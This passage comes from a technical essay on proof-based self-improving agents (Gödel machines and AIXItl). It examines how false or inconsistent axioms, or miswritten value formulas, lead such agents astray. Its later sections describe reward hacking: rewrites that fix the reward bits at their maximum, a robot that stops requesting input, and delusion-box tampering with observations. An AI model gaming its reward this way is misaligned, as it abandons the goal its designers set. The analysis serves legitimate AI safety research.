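The rewrite in the earlier example can show what happens when the axioms are consistent but false. Suppose the designer has copied the hardware axioms from the manual of a newer chip, on which a register called i has 16 bits. On the chip in the machine, i has only 8 bits. The axiom for the instruction that adds 1 to i is

∀t ∀n : [n < 65,535 ∧ i(t) = n ∧ the machine adds 1 to i in cycle t] → i(t + 1) = n + 1

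The condition should be n < 255, because on this chip adding 1 to 255 gives 0. The axioms are still consistent, since all of them are true of a machine with the newer chip, so they meet the assumption of the Global Optimality Theorem.

The new software is 300 cells long, and switchprog copies it over the old software as follows:

1. Set i to 0.
2. Copy cell i of the new software into cell i of p.
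3. Add 1 to i.
4. If i is less than 300, return to step 2.
5. Start the new software.

Each cell takes four operations (read, write, add and compare), which accounts for the 1,200 cycles assumed above. From the axiom, the machine proves that i reaches 300 and that the new software then starts. It proves the target theorem with the earlier figures of 19,976 and 19,950. Every inference is correct, so check() hands control to switchprog.

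On the actual chip, i goes from 255 back to 0. Since 0 is less than 300, switchprog copies the first 256 cells again, and keeps doing so for the rest of the machine's life. It never reaches cell 256 or step 5. The output y keeps its last value, and if the environment rewards only new actions, the machine gets no more reward. The old policy would have earned at least 10,000 in reward.

The machine can't repair the damage, because switchprog has overwritten the old policy and proof searcher and never gives up control. A cautious designer might have included a routine in p that keeps a backup of the old software and restores it if rewards fall. Suppose this routine uses 1% of the computing time. The same false axiom in A that made the rewrite look beneficial also implies that the backup will never be needed, so the machine can prove that a rewrite without the routine earns more than one that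 keeps it. A safeguard would have to be in a part of the hardware that switchprog can't write to.

Schmidhuber's earlier success-story algorithm did undo self-modifications, periodically removing those that had not led to faster rewards. He considers the Gödel machine theoretically much more powerful, because the older method only measures whether a change was useful and may keep one that isn't optimal. But measured rewards don't depend on a hardware axiom, and the much later Darwin Gödel Machine also relies on tests instead of proofs. The success-story algorithm wouldn't have saved the machine in this example, though, because the self-modifying program determines when the algorithm runs, and this program is stuck in a loop.

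### Can the machine correct its axioms?

The axioms are part of p, so the machine may edit them, but only after proving from the current axioms that the edit increases expected utility. Schmidhuber's example is a machine that replaces or extends its axioms with theorems derived from them, to speed up later proofs. Likewise, the machine can change its utility function only after proving that the new one is better according to the old one.

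This makes it hard to correct a false axiom. To change 65,535 to 255 in the axiom about i, the machine would have to prove from A that the change increases utility. But A implies that i can hold numbers above 255, so under A the correction only discards true information. The machine might prove that the edit increases utility for an unrelated reason, such as saving memory, but a designer can't rely on that.

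In his answers to frequently asked questions, Schmidhuber argues that later self-changes will not be destructive because the machine makes its first change only if that change is provably useful for all the changes that follow from it. A single proof also covers changes to the way the machine changes itself, so higher levels need no separate proofs. This answers the worry that the machine looks only one step ahead well. But the proof's predictions about later changes all rest on A, and in the overflow example they describe a future for software that never starts. None of his eight answers deals with a false axiom.

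His discussion of probabilistic hardware comes closer. He writes that physical hardware makes errors, so a realistic machine would have no certain theorems, only statements that are true with some probability. Such statements also avoid some contradictions, because a prediction with a probability of 0.99 can turn out wrong without contradicting the observation, unlike a prediction made with certainty.

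This helps with random faults, but not with a systematic error in the description of the hardware. Suppose the designer changes the axiom so that adding 1 to i works with a probability of 0.999999 each time, independently. The chance of at least one fault in 300 additions is then about 0.0003. If a fault ends all future reward, the expected value of switching falls from 19,976 to about 19,970. That is still above 19,950, so the machine proves the target theorem and makes the same fatal switch. The true probability of success at n = 255 is 0, but the new axiom still puts it at 0.999999. The designer would need an axiom that leaves the width of the register open, and to think of that, they would have to suspect that the manual might be wrong.

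### Attempts to build one

In a 2011 conference paper, Bas Steunebrink and Schmidhuber discussed how to implement a Gödel machine (in *Artificial General Intelligence*, edited by Schmidhuber, Thórisson and Looks). They knew of no earlier full implementation, and their own was still in progress. They found the original formulas hard to program. For instance, the target theorem mentions switchbit but not the program it starts, and the original design leaves unclear how the state encodes the reward function and the environment.

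Their solution uses continuations, a concept from programming languages. A continuation represents the instructions that a program is going to run next. The target theorem becomes

u(s, {wait until t; run switchprog}) > u(s, {continue as usual})

To calculate either side, the machine needs s to contain a model of the environment. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber represent this model as a set of bit strings, each with a probability and each describing an environment the machine considers possible. The theorem compares utilities under this model, so it can mislead the machine if none of the strings describes an environment like the actual one.

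They also specify that the machine must evaluate a future state using its current u and reward function, not those of the future state. Otherwise a rewrite could install a utility function that assigns the rewrite a high value. This rule prevents a new formula from being used to justify replacing the designer's, but the machine must then use the designer's formula to evaluate every proposal to replace it, even if that formula was badly chosen.

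The paper describes two ways to establish the target theorem. The machine can derive it from axioms, as in the original design, or it can run both continuations on a copy of its state and drop the candidate if the comparison is still unsettled at time t. In the overflow example, a trial on the actual chip would have prevented the disaster, because the copying loop would have run without finishing. A trial is less useful against a false belief about the environment, since the machine still calculates the expected rewards from its own model.

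Steunebrink and Schmidhuber ran their code on a virtual machine, a program that imitates a computer. They wanted a Gödel machine to be written eventually in assembly language, which corresponds closely to the processor's own instructions, so that it could work with ordinary compiled programs. Someone would then have to write axioms for the processor's entire instruction set, the hardware axioms of the original design. A real processor has many instructions whose special cases are easy to misdescribe.

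The paper also claims that adding a proof searcher to an existing program is "always harmless", because until the first rewrite the searcher uses only a fixed share of the computing time, say half, and a computer twice as fast makes up for the loss. That argument is fair for the period before the first rewrite, but afterwards the outcome depends on u and A. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber warn that a badly chosen utility function leads to a poor program, but they don't give a similar warning about false axioms.

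In *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, Muehlhauser (2013) interviewed Steunebrink about the project two years later, when it was still unfinished. Steunebrink considered one technical problem solved, which was how to let a program inspect and change itself at any moment. His programming system, Sleight, gave a program about 50 million opportunities per second to do so on an ordinary desktop computer. He was still working on encoding the system's operational semantics, the exact rules for what each instruction does, inside a program that the system runs. He said the rules were extremely simple, but Löb's theorem might still be an obstacle. He was also curious how well existing automated provers would handle reasoning about running code that includes the prover itself.

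Sleight prevents programs from crashing the virtual machine they run on, though a program can still easily cripple itself. Steunebrink told Muehlhauser that an agent that changes its own software must be very sure of what it is doing, because "there may be no way back". He didn't expect anyone to be able to simply start a Gödel machine and wait for the results. He thought developers might have to spend a lot of time testing and correcting such systems as they grow, much as parents and schools do with children.

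## Axioms that are inconsistent, false or too weak

In the overflow example, a single false axiom about a register ruined a Gödel machine. AIXItl runs less risk because its axioms concern only programs and numbers, and a designer who uses only PA probably has no false axioms. But proofs in PA can be very long, and some truths have no proof in PA, so a designer has reasons to add axioms, such as an unproved conjecture that shortens many proofs. The new axiom may contradict the old ones, or be false without contradicting them. If the designer adds no axioms, PA may not prove any value claims.

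### Contradictory axioms

An inconsistent system proves every formula in its language, so it proves VA(p) for every program p. AIXItl then admits every program of at most l bits, however inflated its value estimates, and follows the one with the highest estimate.

To win, a program only has to print the largest number it can in t steps, such as a long row of nines, and then an action. Many programs print the same row of nines followed by different actions, so the agent's choice depends on how it breaks ties. Hutter suggests taking the program that comes first in alphabetical order, a rule unrelated to reward. A designer might reject any number above the highest possible value, say 1, but many programs would then print exactly 1, and the tie-break would again determine the action.

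This happens only once the contradiction fits within the proof budget. Suppose the shortest proof of a contradiction has 5,000 bits, and deriving VA(p) from it takes another 1,000 bits for a typical p. With a proof budget of 4,000 bits, AIXItl may work well for its whole life. With 6,000, it follows the program that claims a row of nines. Hutter's expectation that AIXItl approaches AIXI as its limits grow therefore depends on the axioms as well as on computing power. If the axioms are inconsistent, a large enough proof budget always ruins the agent, even if it performed well at lower budgets. A designer can at least test for the collapse after step 1 by looking for a program on the list that always claims more than the highest possible value.

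The agent can also go wrong when the budget is too small for a proof of the contradiction, because one proof of a false VA(p) is enough. In the earlier example, program C claims 0.9 but is worth 0.1. If the system has a short proof of VA(C), the agent follows C even if every other proof within the budget has a true conclusion.

A contradiction can be very hard to reach. Shipman (2019), in *Examples of paraconsistent systems*, asked a mailing list of logicians for a system that is known to be inconsistent but has no known contradiction of feasible length. An artificial example is easy to construct. One can use Gödel's methods to write a formula G that means "PA has no proof of G with fewer than 10^100 symbols". If PA had such a proof, G would be false, and PA could prove that too by checking the proof line by line, so PA would be inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, G is true, and PA can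 prove it by checking every string with fewer than 10^100 symbols, but that proof is astronomically long.

Adding "G is false" to PA as an axiom makes the system inconsistent. But a contradiction with far fewer than 10^100 symbols would yield a short proof of G in PA, and no such proof exists. No real agent would have enough computation to reach the contradiction. The agent could still use the false axiom in short proofs, so in practice it would resemble an agent whose axioms are false but consistent.

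If a Gödel machine has inconsistent axioms, it can prove the target theorem for any rewrite, which is why Schmidhuber's theorem assumes consistency. The machine's observations can also contradict its axioms. If the machine with the false overflow axiom reads 0 in register i when the axiom implies 256, it can then prove that any rewrite is beneficial, including one that fills its memory with zeros. AIXItl doesn't face this danger, because its inputs never enter its proofs.

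### What consistency rules out

Whether a false axiom must lead to a contradiction depends on its logical form. For example, Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, has the form "for all n, n passes this test", where a program can carry out the test for any given n. If a designer adds the conjecture to PA and it is false, then some even number fails the test, and PA can prove this by checking the finitely many pairs of smaller numbers. The enlarged system is therefore inconsistent.

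The same argument applies to every statement of this form. *On the Truth of Gödelian and Rosserian Sentences* (2020) notes that a system containing basic arithmetic is consistent exactly when all its "for all" theorems are true.

The twin prime conjecture has a more complex form: for every n, there is a pair of primes above n that differ by 2. If it is false, there is a last pair, but refuting the conjecture requires a proof that no later pair exists, which is a statement about infinitely many numbers. PA may be unable to prove that, in which case adding the false conjecture to PA creates no contradiction.

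VA(p) has the same form as the twin prime conjecture. To see this, let V_n(p, h) be the part of the value that a program finds by running every environment program of at most n bits against p for n steps. Because rewards are never negative, V_n never falls as n grows, and it approaches the value V. A claim w is therefore no higher than V if, for every margin ε above 0, there exists an n with V_n > w − ε. The margin is necessary because V_n may approach V without reaching it. If V_1, V_2 and V_3 are 1/2, 3/4 and 7/8, and so on, then V is 1 and a claim of 1 is correct, but every V_n is below 1. With this definition, VA(p) becomes

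∀h ∀s ∀ε ∃n : if p prints the claim w within s steps of reading h, then V_n(p, h) > w − ε

A program can check the part after the colon for any given h, s, ε and n. If VA(p) is false, then for some history, p's claimed value is higher than the total reward from all the environment programs, however long they run. To refute VA(p), the system would have to prove that running more of these programs for longer will never bring the total up to that value. A consistent system may be unable to prove this, and may instead prove VA(p).

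AIXItl therefore needs a system that is Σ₁-sound, which is a stronger property than consistency. A system is Σ₁-sound if all its theorems of the form "there exists an n that passes this test" are true. A system without this property proves that some number passes a test when no number does, as *Doubly partially conservative sentences* (2025) explains. If a Σ₁-sound system proves VA(p), it also proves the "there exists" statement for each particular history, number of steps and margin. Because the system is Σ₁-sound, all of these statements are true, so VA(p) is true as well.

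Σ₁-soundness is weaker than full soundness, since a Σ₁-sound system may still prove false statements of more complicated forms. It also has an equivalent condition that doesn't mention truth. According to *Godel-Rosser's Incompleteness Theorems for Non-Recursively Enumerable Theories* (2015), a system that can verify every successful test is Σ₁-sound exactly when it never proves that some number passes a test while also proving, for each particular number, that it fails. This equivalence doesn't hold for statements with more alternations of "for all" and "there exists". Georg Kreisel showed in 1955 that even ω-consistency, which extends the condition to all properties of numbers, doesn't exclude false theorems of those forms.

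These results apply to arithmetic but not to axioms about physical objects. The false overflow axiom has the "for all" form, yet it led to no contradiction until the machine read the register. PA is enough to calculate whether 40 is the sum of two primes, but the hardware axioms alone aren't enough to show that a chip turns 255 into 0.

### A reward that exists only in the proof

A consistent system with a false axiom can mislead AIXItl. In an invented example, the designer adds the axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA. If PA is consistent, the new axiom is false but creates no contradiction.

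The agent chooses between actions a and b in a single cycle, with a reward between 0 and 1. One of the environment programs, D, has weight 1/16. After action b, D gives no reward. After action a, it searches through all proofs in PA and gives a reward of 1 as soon as it finds a proof of 0 = 1. No such proof exists, so D searches forever and never gives a reward.

| | Action a | Action b |
|---|---|---|
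| Value from all other environments | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Value from D | 0 | 0 |
| True value | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Provable value from D | 1/16 = 0.0625 | 0 |
| Provable total | 0.5625 | 0.53 |

One policy program proposes a and claims 0.56. Another proposes b and claims 0.53. Both claim 0 after every other history. The system proves VA for the first program as follows:

1. By the new axiom, PA has a proof of 0 = 1.
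2. D tries every possible proof in order, so it eventually finds this one.
3. D therefore pays a reward of 1 after action a, which adds 1/16 to the value of a.
4. The other environments contribute 0.50, so the value of a is at least 0.5625.
5. The program's claim of 0.56 is below this, and its other claims are all 0, so VA holds.

The agent compares 0.56 with 0.53 and takes action a, which is worth 0.03 less than b. A larger proof budget can't correct this, because step 1 of AIXItl only adds programs to the list and never checks whether any should be removed.

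Experience helps only a little. D never produces an input, so the agent can rule it out when it receives its next input. But other environment programs behave normally for 10 or 1,000 cycles before they begin the same search, and the agent can't rule them out until then.

The example extends to any system that proves that some number passes a test when none does. D can be replaced with an environment that rewards action a after finding such a number. With a large enough proof budget, the system then proves VA for some program that overclaims. Therefore, every program AIXItl admits satisfies VA at every budget exactly when the system is Σ₁-sound.

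A consistent system still limits how far a program can overclaim. If the environment weights add up to at most 1, PA can prove that no action in this example is worth more than 1. The system can therefore refute VA for a program that claims a value written as a row of nines, and because the system is consistent, it can't prove VA for that program. In a single cycle, a provable claim can exceed the true value by at most the total weight of the environments that the axioms misdescribe.

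An axiom can have the same fault as "PA is inconsistent" but look harmless enough to be added by accident. For example, a designer might expect a program p to halt eventually and add "p halts" to PA. *The pattern of consistency strength for membership in a computably enumerable set* (2026) gives a program p for which PA proves the equivalence of two statements, that ZFC, the standard set theory, is consistent and that PA with the axiom "p halts" is consistent.

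If ZFC is consistent, this program never halts. If it did halt, PA could prove it by retracing the run, and the axiom would add nothing. PA could then prove that its own consistency implies that of ZFC. But ZFC proves that PA is consistent, so ZFC would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. The axiom "p halts" is therefore false but never leads to a contradiction. Even to be sure that the axiom is consistent, the designer would have to trust ZFC, a much stronger system than PA.

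### How the prior changes the size of the error

A weight of 1/16 means that D is 4 bits long. On an ordinary reference machine, D would have to contain the axioms of PA and a proof checker. If this takes 500 bits, D has a weight of 2^−500, or about 3 × 10^−151, and the false axiom can change the agent's choice only between actions of almost exactly equal value. Other environment programs may contain the same search, but each also needs the extra bits, so their combined weight should be similarly small. This is an estimate rather than a proof, because the false axiom may also imply that some much shorter program halts when in fact it never halts.

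A contrived prior can make the error large. Leike and Hutter prove that a universal prior remains universal if all its weights are scaled down and the freed weight is given to any one environment it already covers. They use this to build the prior that punishes any deviation from a chosen policy, but the same construction also works for D.

Suppose D has a weight of 1/2, and environments with nearly all of the remaining weight give a reward of 1 for b and 0 for a. The value of b is then slightly less than 0.5 and the value of a is almost 0, but the false axiom allows a proof that a's value is at least 0.5. The agent takes a and loses almost 0.5 in expected reward. This is the worst possible case for a single cycle, because a larger weight on D would leave less for environments in which b is better, and a smaller one would add less to the provable value of a.

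The same axiom can therefore be almost harmless with one prior and ruinous with another, so a designer can't judge the axioms without considering the prior. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) says more generally that if a proof-based agent's goal concerns the environment, proofs about that goal depend on "arbitrarily assumed prior probabilities".

AIXItl also discards information that could help a designer find the error. The reference manual for the proof language Lean warns that false or contradictory axioms "undermine the very foundations of proofs". Lean therefore records which axioms each proof uses. AIXItl keeps the program p but discards the proof of VA(p). With a similar record, the designer could see that the claim of 0.56 depends on the added axiom, while the claim of 0.53 may need only PA. The record would help only a designer who already doubted the added axiom.

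### The Gödel prior

Axioms can also be true but too weak to be useful. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike constructs a reference machine on which PA can't prove VA(p) for any program p, and calls the result the Gödel prior. He assumes rewards are scaled so that no value exceeds 1.

Let U be an ordinary reference machine, and let q be a program that lists the consequences of PA and halts if it finds a contradiction. The new machine, U′, does the following when it runs a program in cycle k:

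1. Run q for k steps.
2. If q has halted, print a value claim of 2.
3. Run the program as U would.

If PA is consistent, q never halts, so U′ always gives the same output as U. Every program has the same length on both machines, every environment has the same weight, and every policy has the same value. Yet Leike's theorem states that on U′, if PA is consistent, AIXItl's list of admitted programs is empty for every time limit t, length limit l and proof budget. The proof goes as follows:

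1. Suppose q halts after some number of steps, s. From cycle s onwards, U′ prints a claim of 2 for every program p.
2. No value is above 1, so this claim is too high and VA(p) is false. That includes programs that would claim 0 or print nothing on U.
3. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves "if q halts, then VA(p) is false" for every p.
4. It follows that PA also proves "if VA(p) is true, then q never halts".
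5. If PA proved VA(p) for even one program, it would therefore prove that q never halts, and so that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent PA can't prove this.

AIXItl then has no program to follow, so it can't choose an action. A designer could specify a default action, but the agent would then take it in every cycle.

A program that always claims 0 is always correct, because rewards are never negative, and on an ordinary machine PA can easily prove this. On U′, VA is still true of the program but has no proof of any length. Hutter mentions true but unprovable cases of VA(p) as a limitation that might exclude some good programs, but the Gödel prior excludes all good programs.

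It also refutes, at least for a system like PA, Hutter's argument that provable claims can come as close as desired to the best possible value. His argument relies on programs that add up environments for longer and longer. These programs still exist on U′, and their claims are still correct, but to prove VA for any of them, PA must prove that U′ never replaces a claim with 2.

PA can rule this out for any particular cycle. For cycle 1,000, the proof only has to trace q for 1,000 steps and confirm that q hasn't halted. AIXItl could therefore still work on U′ if, in every cycle, it required only a proof of the current claim after the current history. With a finite horizon, each proof concerns only finitely many steps of q. On U′ this cycle-by-cycle check is not a special case of the original method, although Hutter thought it was, because a program can justify every claim it makes and still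 have no proof of VA(p).

Unlike the other bad priors, the Gödel prior has no effect on AIXI, which depends on the values of policies and not on proofs about them. Its machine, U′, also passes a test that some have proposed for natural machines, which requires that programs for an ordinary machine need only a short translator to run on the new one, and vice versa. Leike calculates that programs for U run on U′ with no extra bits. In the other direction, the translator needs little more than a description of U and of PA. He still calls U′ unnatural, and it seems unlikely that anyone would build a search for contradictions into a computer by accident.

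A designer who uses an ordinary machine therefore has little reason to expect an empty list, and if the list were empty, would see that before the agent acted. But the theorem shows that the set of admitted programs depends on how the designer describes the machine, even when the description doesn't affect what the machine does.

### Adding a consistency axiom

An obvious reply is to add the axiom "PA is consistent". The enlarged system, PA⁺, proves that q never halts, and therefore that U′ and U agree in every cycle. If PA can prove a program valid on U, PA⁺ can then prove it valid on U′, though the proof is slightly longer.

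This requires little additional trust from someone who already believes the axioms of PA, because true axioms can't lead to a contradiction. But the designer has to supply the new axiom, because an agent that reasons within PA can't prove it. Weaver (2013) calls this limit "an unhappy but familiar phenomenon" in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*.

Also, the new axiom solves the problem only for U′. If q searches for contradictions in PA⁺ instead, the resulting machine leaves the list empty again, because PA⁺ can't prove its own consistency either. Leike notes that his theorem holds for every formal system with this limitation. The designer can add "PA⁺ is consistent" as a further axiom, but the new system will fail on another machine.

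Adding a stronger axiom that PA is sound, rather than just consistent, doesn't end the sequence. *On some generalizations of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem* (2026) proves that no sound system in a wide class can prove its own soundness. This class includes systems whose axioms no program could list in full.

The designer might try to cover all the enlarged systems at once with an axiom that refers to itself, "PA together with this axiom never proves a contradiction". Logicians can construct such a formula, but the resulting system contains PA and proves its own consistency, so it is inconsistent by Gödel's second theorem. AIXItl would then have a list of every program instead of an empty list, and with a sufficient proof budget it would follow the row of nines.

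In practice, the designer chooses both the machine and the axioms, and needs only enough axioms for that machine. The endless sequence is a problem only for someone who wants a single formal system that works with every machine.

Adding a true axiom can do more serious harm if the system already contains a false one. Let T be the system from the example with D, which consists of PA and the axiom "PA is inconsistent". T is consistent, so the statement "T is consistent" is true. But T contains all the axioms of PA, so if T is consistent, PA is too. Adding the statement to T therefore gives a system that proves both that PA is consistent and that it is inconsistent. The proof of this contradiction is fairly short, so a moderate budget is enough to reach it. After the addition, an agent that had been losing 0.03 in expected reward follows whichever program claims the highest value.

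*On Arithmetical Truth of the Self-Referential Sentences* (2016) observes that requiring a system to be consistent with its own consistency axiom is strictly stronger than requiring the system alone to be consistent. *On Godel's "Much Weaker" Assumption* (2022) describes a general condition, Σ₁-soundness, that makes adding such axioms safe. A system is Σ₁-sound exactly when adding every true "for all" statement, including true consistency axioms, would create no contradiction. AIXItl needs the same property to exclude false value claims. A Σ₁-sound system remains Σ₁-sound when a designer adds a true consistency axiom. But PA can't prove its own Σ₁-soundness, since Σ₁-soundness implies consistency, so the designer has to trust the system on other grounds.

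## Value formulas that do not say what was meant

If the proof system is Σ₁-sound, every program that AIXItl admits satisfies VA(p), but this is only useful if VA(p) is the right condition. If the designer changes one term or leaves out one case, the agent may follow a useless program even though the axioms are true and the proofs are correct. A Gödel machine's reward formula carries the same risk.

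### Comparing a claim with the wrong value

VA(p) requires a program to claim no more than V_k(p, h), the value of its own policy. Suppose the designer instead writes V*_k(h), the highest value any policy could achieve after history h. The new formula still seems to forbid exaggeration, since no program may claim more than the best possible result.

Suppose that in a single cycle action a is worth 0.9 and action b is worth 0.1. Program R calculates both values and claims 0.9. It then looks up a digit of π, a different one for each history, and takes a if the digit is even and b if it is odd. R passes because it is easy to prove that its claim never exceeds V*. Program H always takes a, but spends less time on its estimate and claims 0.8. AIXItl follows R because its claim is higher, and earns about 0.5 on average, although H would earn 0.9. The original VA excludes R because R claims 0.9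 even when it then takes b.

The altered formula tests how well a program estimates rather than how well it acts, so it favours programs that spend all their t steps on the estimate. A program that outputs an estimate of 0.9 and always takes b would also pass.

V* and a program's own value are easy to confuse. To show that provable claims can approach the best possible value, Hutter describes a program that approximates V* for a fixed number of steps, claims the figure it has reached, and proposes the corresponding action. By construction, the claim is no higher than V*. But for the claim to be no higher than the program's own value, the program must later carry out the rest of the plan behind the figure. If it starts afresh in each cycle, it may not find the plan again, because the history is longer and the number of steps is the same. Hutter notes that the approximation isn't equally good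 in every cycle, but considers this unimportant because AIXItl can change programs. However, it matters for VA(p), which concerns what p would earn by itself. A program that stores its plan and follows it until it finds a better one avoids the problem.

### Leaving out some of the histories

VA(p) covers every history h. Omitting "∀h" from the front of the formula may change nothing, because many formal systems have a rule that derives "for all h, A" from a proof of A in which h is an unspecified variable. But if the designer takes h to mean the current history, the formula restricts only the claims in cycle 1, because AIXItl looks for proofs before it receives any input, when the history is empty. A program that claims 0 in cycle 1 and a row of nines in every later cycle would then pass, and the agent would follow it from cycle 2 onwards.

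A subtler mistake is to make VA(p) cover only the histories that p itself would produce. Hutter's ordinary policies read only the inputs, since a program can work out its own earlier actions. A designer might apply this convention to VA(p), but in AIXItl other programs choose many of the actions. Suppose program G proposes action a in cycle 1 and makes correct claims as long as the agent follows its proposals. If the agent ever departs from them, G claims a value written as a row of nines. G satisfies the narrower formula, and a test that ran G alone would find no fault. But if another program wins cycle 1 and takes action b, the agent follows G in every later cycle.

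### Programs that print nothing

VA(p) is vacuously true for a program that only loops forever, because the program never prints a claim, and the proof of this is short.

This is nearly harmless in AIXItl. The timer gives the looping program a claim of 0, so the agent follows it only if every other claim is also 0. If rewards could be negative, the best program might correctly claim −1, while the arbitrary action that the timer enters for the looping program leads to −50. Since 0 is greater than −1, the agent would follow the looping program.

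A mismatch between how the formula defines a program's output and how the agent reads it can do harm even when rewards are never negative. Many definitions count only what a program has printed when it halts. Under such a definition, a program that prints a row of nines and an action, then loops forever, has no output and so satisfies VA(p). But if the agent reads the claim as soon as it appears, the row of nines is the highest claimed value, and the agent takes that program's action. Hutter's definition excludes this case because it counts whatever p writes before it reads the next input.

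The designer could also require p to print a claim and an action after every history. That would exclude programs that loop forever, but also every useful program without a proof that it always finishes.

### The proved program and the running program

AIXItl proves VA(p) in step 1, but step 3 adds a timer to p, which can change what p does. Hutter doesn't discuss whether the proved bound still holds for the timed program. The following example is an analysis of his nine steps, not a result from his paper.

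The agent has two cycles and a time limit of 10,000 steps per cycle. For simplicity, we count a single environment with a weight of 1. Action b earns 0.4 in cycle 1 and nothing in cycle 2. Action a earns nothing in cycle 1, but the agent then receives a large number as input and earns 1 in cycle 2 if it outputs the number's prime factors. Program F proposes a at once, but would need a million steps to find the factors in cycle 2. Program B proposes b.

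| | F as proved | F with the timer | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim in cycle 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Action in cycle 1 | a | a | b |
| Cycle 2 | finds the factors | stops after 10,000 steps; claim 0, arbitrary action | earns nothing more |
| Total reward | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |

F is slow but makes no false claims, so VA(F) is true and step 1 keeps F. The timed version makes the same claim in cycle 1 but doesn't fulfil it, so it violates VA. AIXItl follows it because 1 is greater than 0.4. If no other program can find the factors in time, the agent earns 0. The proved bound therefore doesn't carry over.

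Theorem 14 still holds, because it guarantees only that AIXItl's claims are at least as high as B's. This guarantee covers only programs that always finish in time, but the algorithm doesn't restrict its choice to those programs.

The designer can close this gap by adding the timer first and then requiring a proof of VA for the timed program. A sound system has no such proof for F.

Switching between programs is a separate problem, and it arises even if every program is fast. In the earlier example, AIXItl gave up 0.3 in value because program B lowered its claim and a worse program took over. A stronger condition would prevent this: a program's claim must be no higher than the expected reward in the current cycle plus the program's own expected claim in the next one. With two cycles, the argument runs as follows:

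1. In cycle 2, the last one, no program may claim more than its action is expected to earn. The agent follows the highest claim, so it expects to earn at least as much as any program claims.
2. In cycle 1, the winning program's claim is at most its expected reward now plus its own expected claim in cycle 2.
3. By line 1, the agent expects to earn at least that second amount in cycle 2, whichever program it follows then.
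4. The agent's expected total is therefore at least the highest claim in cycle 1.

The same argument works backwards from any finite horizon. The condition also excludes the timed version of F, which claims 1, earns nothing and then claims 0. But it excludes some good programs too, such as one whose claims fall only because it has less time to justify them.

### A reward axiom about two bits

Schmidhuber gives a sample reward axiom for the Gödel machine. Leaving out the limits on t₁ and t₂, it is

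∀t₁ ∀t₂ : s₁₇:₁₈(t₂) = "11" → R(t₁, t₂) = R(t₁, t₂ − 1) + 3

R(t₁, t₂) is the total reward from cycle t₁ to cycle t₂. It rises by 3 in every cycle when bits 17 and 18 of the machine's state are both 1. Schmidhuber assumes that only external inputs can change these bits, but he states this in the text, not in the formula.

Suppose the input "11" is meant to indicate that a robot has delivered a parcel. The robot needs 100 cycles per parcel and has 1,000,000 cycles left, so the designer expects a total reward of about 30,000. If the software can write to the two bits, a rewrite that permanently sets both to 1 earns almost 3,000,000.

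The machine can prove the target theorem for this rewrite. If there are no other rewards, no policy can earn more than 3 per cycle. Waiting is then worse if the old software would leave the bits at another value for longer than the rewrite takes to install. No axiom is false, because the reward axiom defines what counts as reward.

Protecting the bits from the software isn't enough. In Schmidhuber's design, an input can change only after a program requests a new one. If bits 17 and 18 are part of the input, the robot can deliver one parcel, receive "11" and never request another input. The bits then remain at 11 and the total rises by 3 in every cycle. This satisfies both the formula and Schmidhuber's assumption that only external inputs change the bits.

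A better axiom would count each new input once. The robot could still earn the reward by producing the right signal at its sensor without delivering anything.

### Tampering with the reward signal

Hutter doubted that AIXI would interfere with its own reward signal and compared it to people who avoid hard drugs because of the long-term consequences. But people who avoid drugs usually care about things other than the pleasure the drugs provide, while AIXI's value formula contains only the reward. A later paper that Hutter co-wrote, *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, refers instead to AIXI's "eventual degeneration into reward hijacking".

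That paper cites Ring and Orseau (2011). Their *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* studies agents that can change their own inputs using what it calls a delusion box. According to the online entry *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, had earlier made a similar argument about AIXI's reward channel.

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, restates the argument. In each cycle the agent chooses an ordinary action and a function d. The environment sends an observation o, and the agent receives d(o). The reward is part of the observation, so the agent can choose a function that always shows the highest reward, 1. Let P be the probability, in the agent's estimation, that the delusion box exists, and let r be the average reward it expects without using the box, where r is below 1. Then:

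- using the box is worth at least P, because it yields 1 if the box exists;
- not using it is worth at most r·P + (1 − P).

If r is 0.8, not using the box is worth at most 1 − 0.2P, so using it is better once P exceeds about 0.83. At P = 0.9, for example, using the box is worth at least 0.9, and not using it is worth at most 0.82. The agent can bring P as close to 1 as it likes by exploring.

Hibbard notes that these arguments are written formally but aren't complete proofs. The part about exploration seems the weakest, because an agent whose prior predicts a severe punishment for experiments may never try the box. Otherwise, the argument doesn't depend on how the agent assigns probabilities to histories. Ring and Orseau also apply it to agents that pursue a goal defined by observations and to agents rewarded for correct predictions. An agent that seeks knowledge is an exception, because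 it doesn't consistently choose the box.

Proofs do not protect AIXItl against this. A policy that uses the box has a high value V, because V adds up the rewards the agent receives. The policy can therefore claim a high value without violating VA(p).

### Utility functions about a model of the world

Hibbard proposes defining utility by the state of the world instead of by observations. He gives the example of his dogs, whose happiness matters to him. He can't see or hear them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges how happy they are from his mental model of the house. A false picture of contented dogs would only make that model less accurate.

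His agent first uses its history h to find the most probable model of the environment, q₀. It then calculates

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q₀) · u(h, z)

Here z is a possible history of the model's internal states, and u(h, z) is the utility if z happened. The designer has to write u before the agent has learned q₀, so they must describe the relevant objects in a way that an algorithm can later match with parts of the model.

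Hibbard tests the idea on a world of three bits, s, r and v. In each step, r takes the previous value of s, and v takes the previous value of r. The new s is 1 if exactly one of the previous r and v was 1, and 0 otherwise, but with 1% probability this value is flipped. The agent sees s and v but not r, and has a utility of 1 whenever it guesses r correctly. It also has a delusion box, which lets it replace what it sees with two bits of its choice.

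As long as the agent leaves the box off, it always guesses correctly, because r is now what s was one step earlier. If it turns the box on for one step, it misses that value of s and has to calculate it, so it is only 99% certain of the next r. The longer the box stays on, the more random changes the agent misses, and its chance of guessing correctly approaches 50%. Hibbard proves that this agent won't use the box. An agent with a utility of 1 for seeing two 1s would turn it on at once.

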